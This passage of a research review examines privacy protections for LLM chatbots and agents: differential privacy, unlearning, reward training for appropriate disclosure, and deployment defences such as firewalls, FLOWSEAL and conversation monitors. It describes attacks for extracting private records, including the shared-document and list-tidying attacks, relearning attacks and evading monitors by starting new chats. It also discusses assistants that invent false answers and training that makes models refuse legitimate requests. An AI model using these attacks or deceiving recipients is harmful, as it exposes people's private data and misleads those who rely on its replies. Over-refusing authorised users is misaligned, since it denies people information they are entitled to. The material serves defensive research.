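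VaultGemma has a billion parameters, and Google Research called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
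| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The VaultGemma Team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The loss is largest in general knowledge, perhaps because the noise added during training hides rare public facts as well as private ones. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may instead be due to its newer training recipe.

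Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute than applying it throughout training. This could protect the customer conversations a company uses to adapt a model, but the VaultGemma Team warns that the model may already have memorised personal details in its earlier training.

### When the same text appears several times

The VaultGemma Team tested their model on about a million training passages. They gave it 50 tokens from each and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They found no memorised passages, even when they allowed small differences.

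Diwan and colleagues chose 14,460 passages that models are more likely to memorise, each of which appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 per cent and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6 per cent.

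The results are consistent with the guarantee, which protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens and counts every repetition as a separate record. If the same number appears in k sequences, the bound for all k together uses k × ε. The next table applies this to the one-in-a-million chance from the example, leaving out δ, which adds almost nothing.

| Sequences containing the number | Combined ε | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
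|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 in a million |
| 2 | 4 | 55 in a million |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 14 | No limit |

Google's sampling included some documents up to seven times, and the web contains further copies of many texts. The bound is a worst case, so the actual risk may be much lower. But someone whose details appear on many pages can't rely on an ε of 2, so removing duplicates is still worthwhile with differential privacy.

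Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 single-turn prompts to VaultGemma, asking for the contact details of people with common names. Two replies contained details that matched a real person. The researchers stress that they can't tell whether the model had memorised these details, because they had no access to its training data.

### Unlearning

A developer that finds a private phone number in a finished model can try unlearning. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) defines the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as if the developer had trained it from scratch without the unwanted text, while keeping its other abilities.

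*Exact unlearning* guarantees a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted text. To limit the retraining this requires, a developer can split the training data into parts and save intermediate versions of the model, then retrain only what the text affected. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes exact unlearning as prohibitively expensive for large language models. Developers therefore use *approximate unlearning*, for example by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less probable. Verifying that this has worked is hard because the ideal comparison is a model retrained without the text, and the developer chose approximate unlearning to avoid that retraining.

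Removed facts can also return through a *relearning attack*, in which someone trains the altered model on a small part of the removed material. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) cites research from 2024 showing that this can rapidly restore the unwanted knowledge. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), most methods are vulnerable because they mainly change the strongest patterns in a model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. Changing weaker patterns as well made the knowledge much harder to restore in tests that included biology and cybersecurity.

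Those tests didn't involve personal data. A stalker who already has Maria's number gains nothing by training the model on it again. The greater danger is that someone who knows a few of the removed details could train the model on those and recover the rest. An ordinary chatbot user couldn't do this, because it requires the model's weights or access to a fine-tuning service.

Ko and colleagues extracted memorised text from models that had been through refusal training, so such training is no substitute for removing the data.

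### Why differential privacy cannot protect a record in the context

None of these methods would have kept Maria's scan from her manager. The clinic's chatbot read her record in its context. The record had never been in the training data, so neither private training nor unlearning could have protected it.

Applying the same guarantee to the chatbot's replies would make the chatbot useless. Suppose it had a 1 per cent chance of guessing Maria's appointment time without the record. With the record and an ε of 2, it could give the right time in at most about 7.4 per cent of conversations, even to Maria.

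*It Takes Two* (2026) distinguishes differential privacy from contextual integrity. Differential privacy requires the output to stay almost the same when any one record is added, whatever the situation. Contextual integrity requires the reply to stay the same only when the added information is inappropriate for the task, and otherwise to use what the task needs. A model therefore has to learn to tell appropriate information from inappropriate information.

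### Rewarding appropriate disclosure

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to distinguish details a task requires from details that are inappropriate to share. They used GPT-4 to invent 729 example tasks, such as writing to a hotel on a user's behalf, that included both kinds of details. The model had to reason about whether each detail belonged in the message before writing the message.

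In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more probable. Lan and colleagues scored each answer by searching it for keywords:

R = (required keywords included ÷ all required keywords) − (restricted keywords included ÷ all restricted keywords)

An answer in the wrong format scored −1. A message with every required keyword and no restricted ones scored 1. A message that revealed everything or nothing scored 0, so the model gained nothing by always sharing or always refusing.

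The next table shows results on 73 examples kept out of training, as reprinted in the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026). Each cell gives the percentage of answers before and after training.

| Model | No restricted details | All required details | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.9 → 75.0 | 62.5 → 67.2 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.6 → 78.1 | 67.2 → 64.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |
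| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9 → 79.7 | 64.3 → 79.7 | 38.1 → 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.8 → 89.1 | 67.3 → 82.8 | 24.5 → 73.4 |

These are large gains, but the test examples came from the same process as the training examples. PrivacyLens is a harder test. It is a separate collection of 493 cases in which an agent writes a message after using tools such as email. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, a summary by the company's researchers, reports that leakage on these cases fell from 50.3 to 33.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 47.9 to 31.1 per cent for Mistral. Both models became slightly more helpful. Llama's leakage hardly changed, from 18.2 to 18.5 per cent. But Llama had often been too unhelpful to leak much, and among its helpful replies leakage fell from 38.9 to 29.4 per cent.

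Keyword scoring is easy to check, but it misses implicit leaks such as the one about Maria's scan.

*It Takes Two* repeated the training and found a less favourable trade-off. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share of answers without restricted details rose from 35.3 to 73.7 per cent, but the share with all the required details fell from 68.2 to 61.1 per cent. For a newer reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, the share that met both conditions rose only from 26.0 to 26.9 per cent.

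The study proposes a different method, in which the model writes reasons for sharing or withholding each detail. Two copies of the model then act as teachers, one given the reasons for sharing and the other the reasons for withholding. Training moves the model towards answers to which both teachers assign high probability. For Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of answers that met both conditions to 57.3 per cent, but the share with all the required details still fell, from 75.3 to 69.3 per cent.

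### PrivAct and a stricter penalty

In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used *preference training*, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. In their system, one model drafts a message, a second criticises it and a third revises it. The researchers sampled four versions at each stage and scored the final messages. They gave each draft or criticism the average score of the messages that followed from it, so the system could learn which early steps led to leaks.

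Let L be the share of the secret items that leaked and H the helpfulness of the message, from 0 to 1. In the strictest setting, the score was:

- R = −min(√L + H², 1) if anything leaked
- R = 0.45 + 0.55 × H² if nothing leaked

PrivAct scores any leak as worse than failing the task, while the formula of Lan and colleagues allows a small leak if the message is useful enough. In PrivAct, a message that does everything the user wants but reveals one of four secrets scores −1, and a useless message that reveals nothing scores 0.45. Under the formula of Lan and colleagues, a message with all the required keywords and one of four restricted ones scores 0.75, and an empty message scores 0.

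Cheng and colleagues tested the system on 99 PrivacyLens cases and sampled ten final messages for each. These are the results for the strictest setting, before and after training:

| Model | Messages that leaked | Cases with a leak in ten tries | Helpfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% → 6.3% | 41.4% → 32.3% | 0.71 → 0.74 |
| Llama 1B | 12.0% → 10.5% | 63.6% → 60.6% | 0.40 → 0.43 |
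| Mistral 7B | 20.0% → 9.4% | 57.6% → 41.4% | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9% → 11.7% | 34.3% → 31.3% | 0.86 → 0.86 |

Only Mistral's share of leaking messages fell by more than a few percentage points, although the share of cases in which Llama 3.1 8B leaked at least once in ten tries also fell by about nine points. PrivAct's headline reduction of 12.32 points is relative to a rival method that leaked more than the untrained Mistral did. Even after training, every model leaked at least once in ten tries in roughly a third of cases or more, so when a user can request several drafts, the protection is much weaker than the first column suggests.

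Cheng and colleagues also report that the trained models did better on ConfAIde, another test of whether models keep secrets, but their figures are mixed. Mistral's error rate in free replies fell from 95.4 per cent to between 80.0 and 83.7 per cent, while Qwen3-4B's rose slightly.

PrivAct's leak rates can't be compared directly with those of Lan and colleagues because the studies used different versions of Mistral, different instructions and different judges. Although both used PrivacyLens, Mistral leaked in 20.0 per cent of messages in one study and 47.9 per cent in the other before any training.

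### Learning from people's judgements

Both studies used lists that language models had helped to write to define what was private. Tamber and colleagues instead used judgements they had collected from 599 people for PrivacyAlign. For each situation, at least two people had compared two messages, marked what each message leaked or left out, and explained their preference.

During training, a judge model read these notes before comparing new messages written for the same situation. The judge was a frozen copy of the model's starting version, so improvements couldn't come from copying a more capable model. The researchers also penalised very short messages, because otherwise a model can avoid leaks by saying almost nothing.

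For comparison, they also trained the same small model, Nemotron 4B, in two other ways. One used the keyword reward and data of Lan and colleagues. The other used a separate *reward model*, which was trained to predict people's preferences and leak labels but didn't have access to their notes during scoring. The table covers 200 test situations with no added privacy instruction.

| Model | Leaked | Left out something needed | Did neither |
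|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 4B, untrained | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron 4B, keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron 4B, reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron 4B, judge with people's notes | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

Training with people's notes halved the leak rate without making the model leave out more information the task needed. The other two rewards also reduced leaks, but partly by making the model withhold useful information. After the best training, Nemotron leaked less often than the much larger Claude Opus 4.7, but it left out necessary information almost five times as often. About two thirds of Nemotron's messages still had at least one fault.

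All these leak rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only situations in which models had already leaked. The verdicts are also uncertain. Two language models made them with the help of people's notes, and in a check on 30 situations, such judges agreed only moderately with the researchers' own labels. The comparison between rewards is more reliable than the individual rates, since the same judges scored every version on the same situations. The comparison doesn't include PrivAct, because Cheng and colleagues had released neither their trained models nor their preference data.

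### How training can block legitimate requests

If a reward only penalises leaks, the safest strategy is to refuse every request. *It Takes Two* showed this by training a model with only the teacher that favoured withholding information. The model leaked less but left out more of what the task required. Training with only the other teacher had the opposite effect.

Balancing the reward can reduce this problem, but it can't help when the context doesn't show who is entitled to the information. Suppose Maria's sister, who is authorised to have it, and Maria's manager, who isn't, type the same words. Training the chatbot to refuse the manager more often will also make it refuse the sister more often.

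The training examples also determine what the model treats as private. A model that has mostly seen medical details marked as restricted may learn to avoid medical details instead of checking who will receive them. It would then refuse to remind Maria of her own scan. Training data therefore needs examples in which the same fact is appropriate to share with one recipient but not with another.

### Tests of one message at a time

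These studies tested behaviour almost entirely in single messages. The model may have read a long history of emails before writing its message, but nobody replied with a second request. Sharma and colleagues classify PrivacyLens, ConfAIde and CIMemories, the main outside tests of these methods, as single-turn.

*It Takes Two* came closest to testing repeated use, by running CIMemories on up to 48 tasks with the same stored memories and five attempts at each task. By the end, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct had leaked about 26 per cent of the facts, the version trained with the keyword reward about 21 per cent, and the version trained with two teachers less than 5 per cent. This is good evidence that training can limit the build-up of leaks across tasks, but none of the recipients pressed for more information.

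A persistent questioner could still undo the benefit of this training. The models learned from honest requests, with private details present only as a distraction, whereas Maria's manager chose his messages to make disclosure seem appropriate. Researchers could test this by running the adaptive audits of Das and colleagues on trained and untrained versions of the same model, with the same questioner and records. They would also need to include requests from people entitled to the information, because the trained version might resist the questioner only by refusing everyone.

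Such an audit should also cover the model's written reasoning. Lan and colleagues tell the model to discuss every personal detail before it answers, but the reward depends only on the answer. A model could therefore receive the full reward for a message that omits Maria's scan, even if its reasoning describes the scan.

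## Tests of protections added in deployment

A clinic that rents access to a model usually can't retrain it, but the clinic controls the surrounding software. It can add a protection at each step between the manager's message and the chatbot's reply. Protections that act earlier depend less on how the model responds to him.

### Checking who is asking

The clinic could instruct the chatbot to check the user's identity. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, includes such an instruction. Before the agent discusses a customer's account, the user must correctly give two of these four details: date of birth, email address, phone number and home address. The telehealth agent in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) accepts an email address alone, or a name and date of birth.

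Maria's manager could pass both checks, because an employer normally has these details on file. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly would give him access. A login, or a code sent to the phone number in Maria's record, would stop him unless he had her password or her phone. These measures would also make access harder for patients who have forgotten a password or changed their number, and for relatives such as Maria's sister, who would need access of their own.

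### Fetching only permitted records

Once software has identified the user, it can limit which records it fetches. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, put a program between the model and the document store. The program checks whether the user's role permits access to a document and, if the document is about an individual, whether the user is assigned to that individual. A nurse therefore can't open the record of a patient she doesn't treat. If any check fails, the model doesn't receive the document. The checks don't depend on how the request is worded, so urgency, role-play and repeated attempts don't change the result.

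Thornton and colleagues checked all 2,520 combinations of 24 people and 105 documents at a fictional clinic, and the program followed its policy every time, which confirms only that it works as designed. Writing the policy is harder than enforcing it. When language models labelled the documents, they judged the level of sensitivity correctly 78 to 86 per cent of the time, but the worst of them got the list of permitted roles right for only 23 per cent of documents. Repeating the same labelling request five times changed between 13 and 124 access decisions, depending on the model and its settings. On 214 cases from court decisions about US health privacy, the most accurate set-up allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. Thornton and colleagues therefore recommend that accountable staff write the rules.

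The program also treats each document as a whole. If one document holds both the time and the type of Maria's scan, a receptionist gets both or neither, so the clinic would have to store them separately to share only one. *Permit* (2026) warns that a model may still infer a restricted fact by combining information it is allowed to use. In a conversation with several people, the check has to cover all of them. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who uses an assistant to answer an email from Bob. If the software checks only Alice's permissions, the reply may pass on a document that Bob isn't allowed to see.

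### Removing details the task doesn't need

Access rules are less useful for a personal assistant, whose user may see everything but wants to share only a little with a restaurant or an insurer. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with two models. Before the conversation starts, the first model picks out the details the user's task requires. The second model receives only those details and talks to the outside party. The outsider's messages never reach the first model, so the outsider can't persuade it to release more. If the task turns out to require another detail, the assistant can ask the user.

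The researchers tested this on tasks such as booking a table, using invented people. The outsider either asked plainly for a detail or added invented circumstances to justify the request, such as an alien invasion. These are the results with Gemini Ultra:

| | Private details withheld: plain question | Private details withheld: invented circumstances | Necessary details shared: plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
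| Ordinary assistant | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |

The protection reduced the assistant's usefulness by about ten percentage points. When asked plain questions, the assistant withheld 96.8 per cent of private details if the first model was given the specific task, but only 68.6 per cent if that model was given just the general area, such as health.

Each of these tests consisted of one question and one answer. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) later adapted AirGapAgent to the multi-turn travel attacks designed by Gomaa and colleagues. With GPT-5 as the assistant, 67.3 per cent of the privacy attacks succeeded. The outsider didn't have to fool the first model, because it could ask for whatever that model had let through. Relevant items passed in full, even when a vaguer version would have been enough.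 Attacks on details unrelated to the trip also succeeded 64.6 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that a single email can mix travel plans with private news, so an email kept for the travel plans lets the private news through too.

### Firewalls

Abdelnabi and colleagues propose changing the level of detail in the user's data instead of passing or blocking whole items. A model rewrites the data before the assistant receives it, replacing a home address with a region, for example, or an exact age with "adult". This model works from fixed rules and receives none of the conversation.

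A second firewall filters the outsider's messages. A model converts each message into fixed fields, such as price per night or star rating, and an ordinary program deletes anything that doesn't fit. An urgent plea has no field, so it never reaches the assistant. Hotel names become labels such as "hotel_3", in case an attacker hides an instruction in a name.

If the clinic's chatbot accepted only a date, a time and a type of visit, Maria's manager couldn't have proposed his game, but Maria also couldn't have asked whether she may eat before her scan.

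Across travel, insurance and house-buying tasks, the two firewalls cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 84.7 to 10.2 per cent for GPT-5 and from 72.9 to 16.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In the travel tasks, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time with no firewall, 29.3 per cent with only the data firewall, 20.7 per cent with only the message firewall and 7.8 per cent with both. GPT-5 completed 95.6 per cent of the travel plan with both firewalls, compared with 96.6 per cent without them. Plan completion fell by about four percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and rose by 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each firewall adds one model call per turn.

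The comparison with AirGapAgent favours the firewalls because it used the two invented travellers whose conversations had supplied the firewalls' rules, but the advantage doesn't depend on this. Against GPT-5 with both firewalls, attacks succeeded 6.4 per cent of the time for those two travellers and 9.1 per cent for two others. Most of the remaining leaks were overly precise details, such as an exact amount where a range would do. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that several vague details can together identify someone. They took their attacks from an existing collection, so a questioner who searched for weaknesses in the firewalls might succeed more often.

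### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

An operator can write a rule into the model's instructions or have a program enforce it. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4.1 struggled to follow several interacting access rules in its instructions. Zhang and Yang used automated search to develop much more careful instructions, which told the assistant to check the sender, ask the data subject for consent, and wait for an answer from that person's own account.

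Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested this procedure with DeepSeek-V3.2. The model leaked only 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of private items under the older attacks, which relied on urgency and forged consent. The researchers then tried three new attacks. In the first, the questioner shared a document and invited the assistant to fill in its section. In the second, the assistant had to tidy a list of true and false statements, and it revealed the true ones by refusing to delete them. The third sent the request and the answer through different channels.

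| Attack | Items leaked: written procedure | Items leaked: FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Tidying a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The written procedure applied only when the assistant received a request for information, and the model didn't treat these tasks as requests. FLOWSEAL, the researchers' own defence, labels private records by owner and uses a program to intercept every attempt to write or share something, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement of what counts as a request. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the text with the protected records without receiving the conversation. This comparison can still be wrong, but a questioner can't persuade the assistant to skip it.

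FLOWSEAL completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, against 44.7 per cent for the written procedure. None of those tasks required private information, so they don't test whether it withholds information it should share. When the data subject was willing to consent, FLOWSEAL passed on only 32.7 per cent of the requested items, against 66.6 per cent for the written procedure. Shim and colleagues explain that it asked for consent less often, but that is probably only part of the reason, since it still asked about 0.7 times per conversation, compared with once for the written procedure. A clinic that used FLOWSEAL might protect Maria from her manager but also turn away her sister. Running it cost under two cents more per conversation than having no defence.

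The same team designed the new attacks and the defence, so other attackers may find weaknesses the team missed. The results still favour putting the decisive check in software, because the written procedure seemed almost perfect against direct questions but was less effective when an attacker proposed a shared task.

### Instructions and shorter histories

Written instructions are more useful when nobody is attacking. In the simulations by Sharma and colleagues, telling models to consider the sender, recipient and task modestly reduced leakage, but several models left out slightly more of what the task needed. In the tests by Shim and colleagues, the shared-document attack still obtained 89.9 per cent of the private items in a single turn despite a similar instruction.

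The clinic could also limit how much of the conversation the model receives. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, clearing the history sharply reduced the disclosure of memorised contact details when the chatbot used retrieval, but the chatbot could no longer follow references to earlier messages. Clearing the history wouldn't protect Maria if the software fetched her record again for the next message.

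### Withholding, generalising and inventing

Someone who asks for time off to attend a job interview may want to hide the reason from their manager. An assistant drafting the message can leave the reason out, call it "a personal matter", or give a false one, such as a training course. *Say Something Else* compares these approaches in 792 invented scenarios with seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each conversation, the assistant replied to a message, and a simulated recipient then wrote two natural follow-ups. Another model read the exchange and tried to guess the private details.

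| Approach | Details guessed exactly after the first reply | After the follow-ups | Increase (points) | Usefulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 27.4% | 33.6% | 6.2 | 0.95 |
| Withhold | 9.6% | 17.9% | 8.3 | 0.82 |
| Generalise | 13.7% | 25.5% | 11.8 | 0.81 |
| Invent | 15.2% | 19.1% | 3.9 | 0.94 |

Generalising would have looked safer than inventing if only the first reply had been tested, but it was less safe after the follow-ups. The vague answers it produced lost the most protection, up to 17.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro (the abstract gives the maximum as 16.3).

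The study concludes that inventing offers the best balance between privacy and usefulness. Its overall score multiplies usefulness by the share of private information that stays hidden, counting a guess in the right category as half a leak. Inventing scored 0.764, withholding 0.730, no protection 0.694 and generalising 0.664. Withholding leaked least, both before and after the follow-ups, but inventing scored higher because it was more useful. In a different score that gave privacy 70 per cent of the weight, withholding was very slightly ahead.

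*Say Something Else* argues that evasive replies make recipients suspicious and prompt more questions. Its evidence for this is weaker than its evidence on leak rates, because the simulated recipient was instructed to follow up when a reply was vague or avoided the point. The increase in leaks after the first reply also makes withholding look worse than it was, because withholding left more details to discover. Assuming that details stayed exposed once guessed, follow-ups revealed about 9 per cent of the remaining details both with withholding and with no protection. The figures were 14 per cent for generalising and 5 per cent for inventing.

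The assistant meant to withhold information also had to avoid saying that anything was private. The study therefore doesn't show how well an open refusal, such as "I can't discuss patients", would prevent leaks.

### Whether an invented answer is acceptable

*Say Something Else* defends invented answers as a way for people to control what others learn about them. It argues that a manager planning cover needs to know when an employee is away, but not why. It excludes medical settings, legal proceedings and cases where false information could endanger someone.

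The defence is persuasive in some cases, such as that of a tenant fleeing domestic violence who tells her landlord she is moving for work. But another of its examples, telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of therapy, is vague and true. Claiming to be at a made-up training course would be false, and a manager who later asked for the certificate might stop trusting the employee. The study also cites the GDPR's approval of pseudonyms in support. Under the GDPR, a pseudonym replaces a person's identity in data and the key is kept separately, which is different from giving someone a false reason.

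Some of the study's material also goes beyond its own limits. The assistant is supposed to invent facts only about its user, but in one example, when a user's partner asks about a disciplinary case at work, it replies that the partner has the wrong name and blames a made-up colleague for a different mistake. The instructions to the model also suggest inventing a salary, which a lender or landlord might rely on.

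An invented answer is easiest to justify when the user has chosen it, it concerns only the user, and the recipient won't base a decision on it. An open refusal is better for the clinic's chatbot, because an invented answer there would meet none of these conditions. Telling the manager that Maria was having a dental check-up would spread false health information about her without her consent, and telling her sister the same thing could cause real harm.

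### Filtering the reply

Software can search a model's reply for personal data before the user sees it. Phone and card numbers are fairly easy to find. In *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025), scanning the output caught obvious leaks. *PrivDrift* adds a language model to its pattern search to detect leaks that the search alone could miss.

A filter that reads one reply at a time is less likely to catch an implicit leak, such as the reply about Maria's scan or a diagnosis that can be inferred from clues in several turns. Even "yes" can be a leak, depending on the question. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, turns that asked for confirmation led to a disclosure 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 to 2.7 per cent for other kinds of turn. In the list-tidying attack, the assistant leaks information through what it doesn't delete, so there may be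 no private text for the filter to find.

Shim and colleagues tested a language model that screened outgoing messages, adapted from part of the firewall design. Their three new attacks still obtained 54.2 to 63.9 per cent of the private items, and the assistant completed only 25.1 per cent of harmless tasks. The result doesn't apply to the full firewall design, because the researchers had switched off the part that reduces the user's data.

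### Monitoring the whole conversation

A monitor can track how much a conversation has revealed in total. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes one for passwords and similar secrets, which an attacker might extract one character at a time. The monitor gives each turn a leakage score and adds up the scores. As the total approaches a limit, the monitor warns, edits the reply or blocks it. The score is a learned estimate, so staying under the limit doesn't guarantee the secret is safe. Clues to a person's medical condition would be harder to score than the characters of a password.

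*CAMP* does something similar for what users reveal to an outside model. It gives each kind of detail a weight, such as 0.60 for a name, 0.30 for an employer and 0.85 for a medical condition. The score for the conversation is the sum, over all kinds of detail mentioned so far, of

weight × (1 + α × number of other kinds mentioned)

If α is 0.1, a name and an employer together score 0.99. A medical condition in a later message raises the total to 2.1. This exceeds a limit of 2.0, so the software replaces the details throughout the history with invented ones, sends that version to the model, and restores the real details in the reply. The user knows the real details, so this avoids deceiving the recipient.

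The replacement does not protect the real name and employer, because the outside company already received them in earlier requests. *CAMP* reports no loss of usefulness, but it tested only four invented conversations. A made-up city would spoil a request for a nearby doctor, and a made-up salary would spoil a mortgage calculation.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 10,000 conversations contain a leak, and a monitor catches nine of them but wrongly stops 1 per cent of the others. It would stop about 109 conversations, only nine of which contained leaks. A questioner could also get around a monitor that tracks each conversation separately by starting a new one, so the clinic would do better to keep a running record of what the chatbot has revealed about each patient across all conversations.

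### Warnings and controls for users

A warning before the user sends a message can prevent a disclosure that a later filter couldn't undo. University at Buffalo School of Management's *Your AI chat may reveal more than you think* (2026) describes a collection of nearly 250,000 real queries with more than 150,000 private phrases marked. The researchers used it to test small models that could run on a user's device. According to co-author Shaojie Tang, such models can detect privacy risks better than much larger cloud models with the right training. Messages could then be checked without leaving the device.

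The announcement covers detection but gives no results on whether people change their messages after a warning. Frequent warnings would interrupt useful conversations, and people might learn to dismiss them.

Some chatbots also let users delete stored memories, turn memory off, or use temporary chats, which stay out of saved history and memory. These controls can stop a fact from one chat turning up in another, a problem Mollaeefar and colleagues saw in some shared conversations, but the user then has to repeat useful background each time. A temporary chat doesn't stop the model from repeating something within the same conversation, and the company still receives the text.

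Many people may never use temporary chats or memory controls. In the surveys described earlier, few UK users had opted out of training and fewer than half of US users expected to review their privacy settings, though neither result directly measures use of these controls.

### Comparing the measures

The tests in this table used different secrets, models and attackers, so the percentages can't rank the measures exactly.

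| Measure | Information it protects | Main cost in usefulness | Strongest multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login or phone code | Records | Can lock out patients and relatives | None described here |
| Software access rules | Retrieved records | Withholds whole documents | None; decisions ignore the conversation |
| AirGapAgent | User's data in the context | About 10 points fewer necessary details shared | Adapted version: 67.3% of attacks succeeded |
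| Two firewalls | User's data in the context | Small for most models; suits only narrow tasks | 10.2% of attacks succeeded with GPT-5, 16.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Written identity and consent procedure | Records in the context | Completed 44.7% of harmless tasks | New attacks obtained 43.8–75.6% of items |
| FLOWSEAL | Records in the context | Passed on only 32.7% of authorised items | At most 3.3% of items leaked |
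| Clearing the history | Memorised data | Loses references to earlier turns | Over 70% less disclosure across ten turns, with retrieval |
| Withholding | User's own details | Usefulness fell from 0.95 to 0.82 | 17.9% guessed after two follow-ups |
| Inventing | User's own details | Little measured loss, but may deceive | 19.1% guessed after two follow-ups |
| Screening outgoing messages | Private facts in replies | Completed 25.1% of harmless tasks | New attacks obtained 54.2–63.9% of items |
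| *CAMP* | User's messages sent to an outside model | Invented details can spoil answers | Four invented conversations |
| Warnings before sending | User's messages | Interrupts the user | None described here |
| Temporary chats and memory controls | Saved chats and memories | User has to repeat background | None described here |
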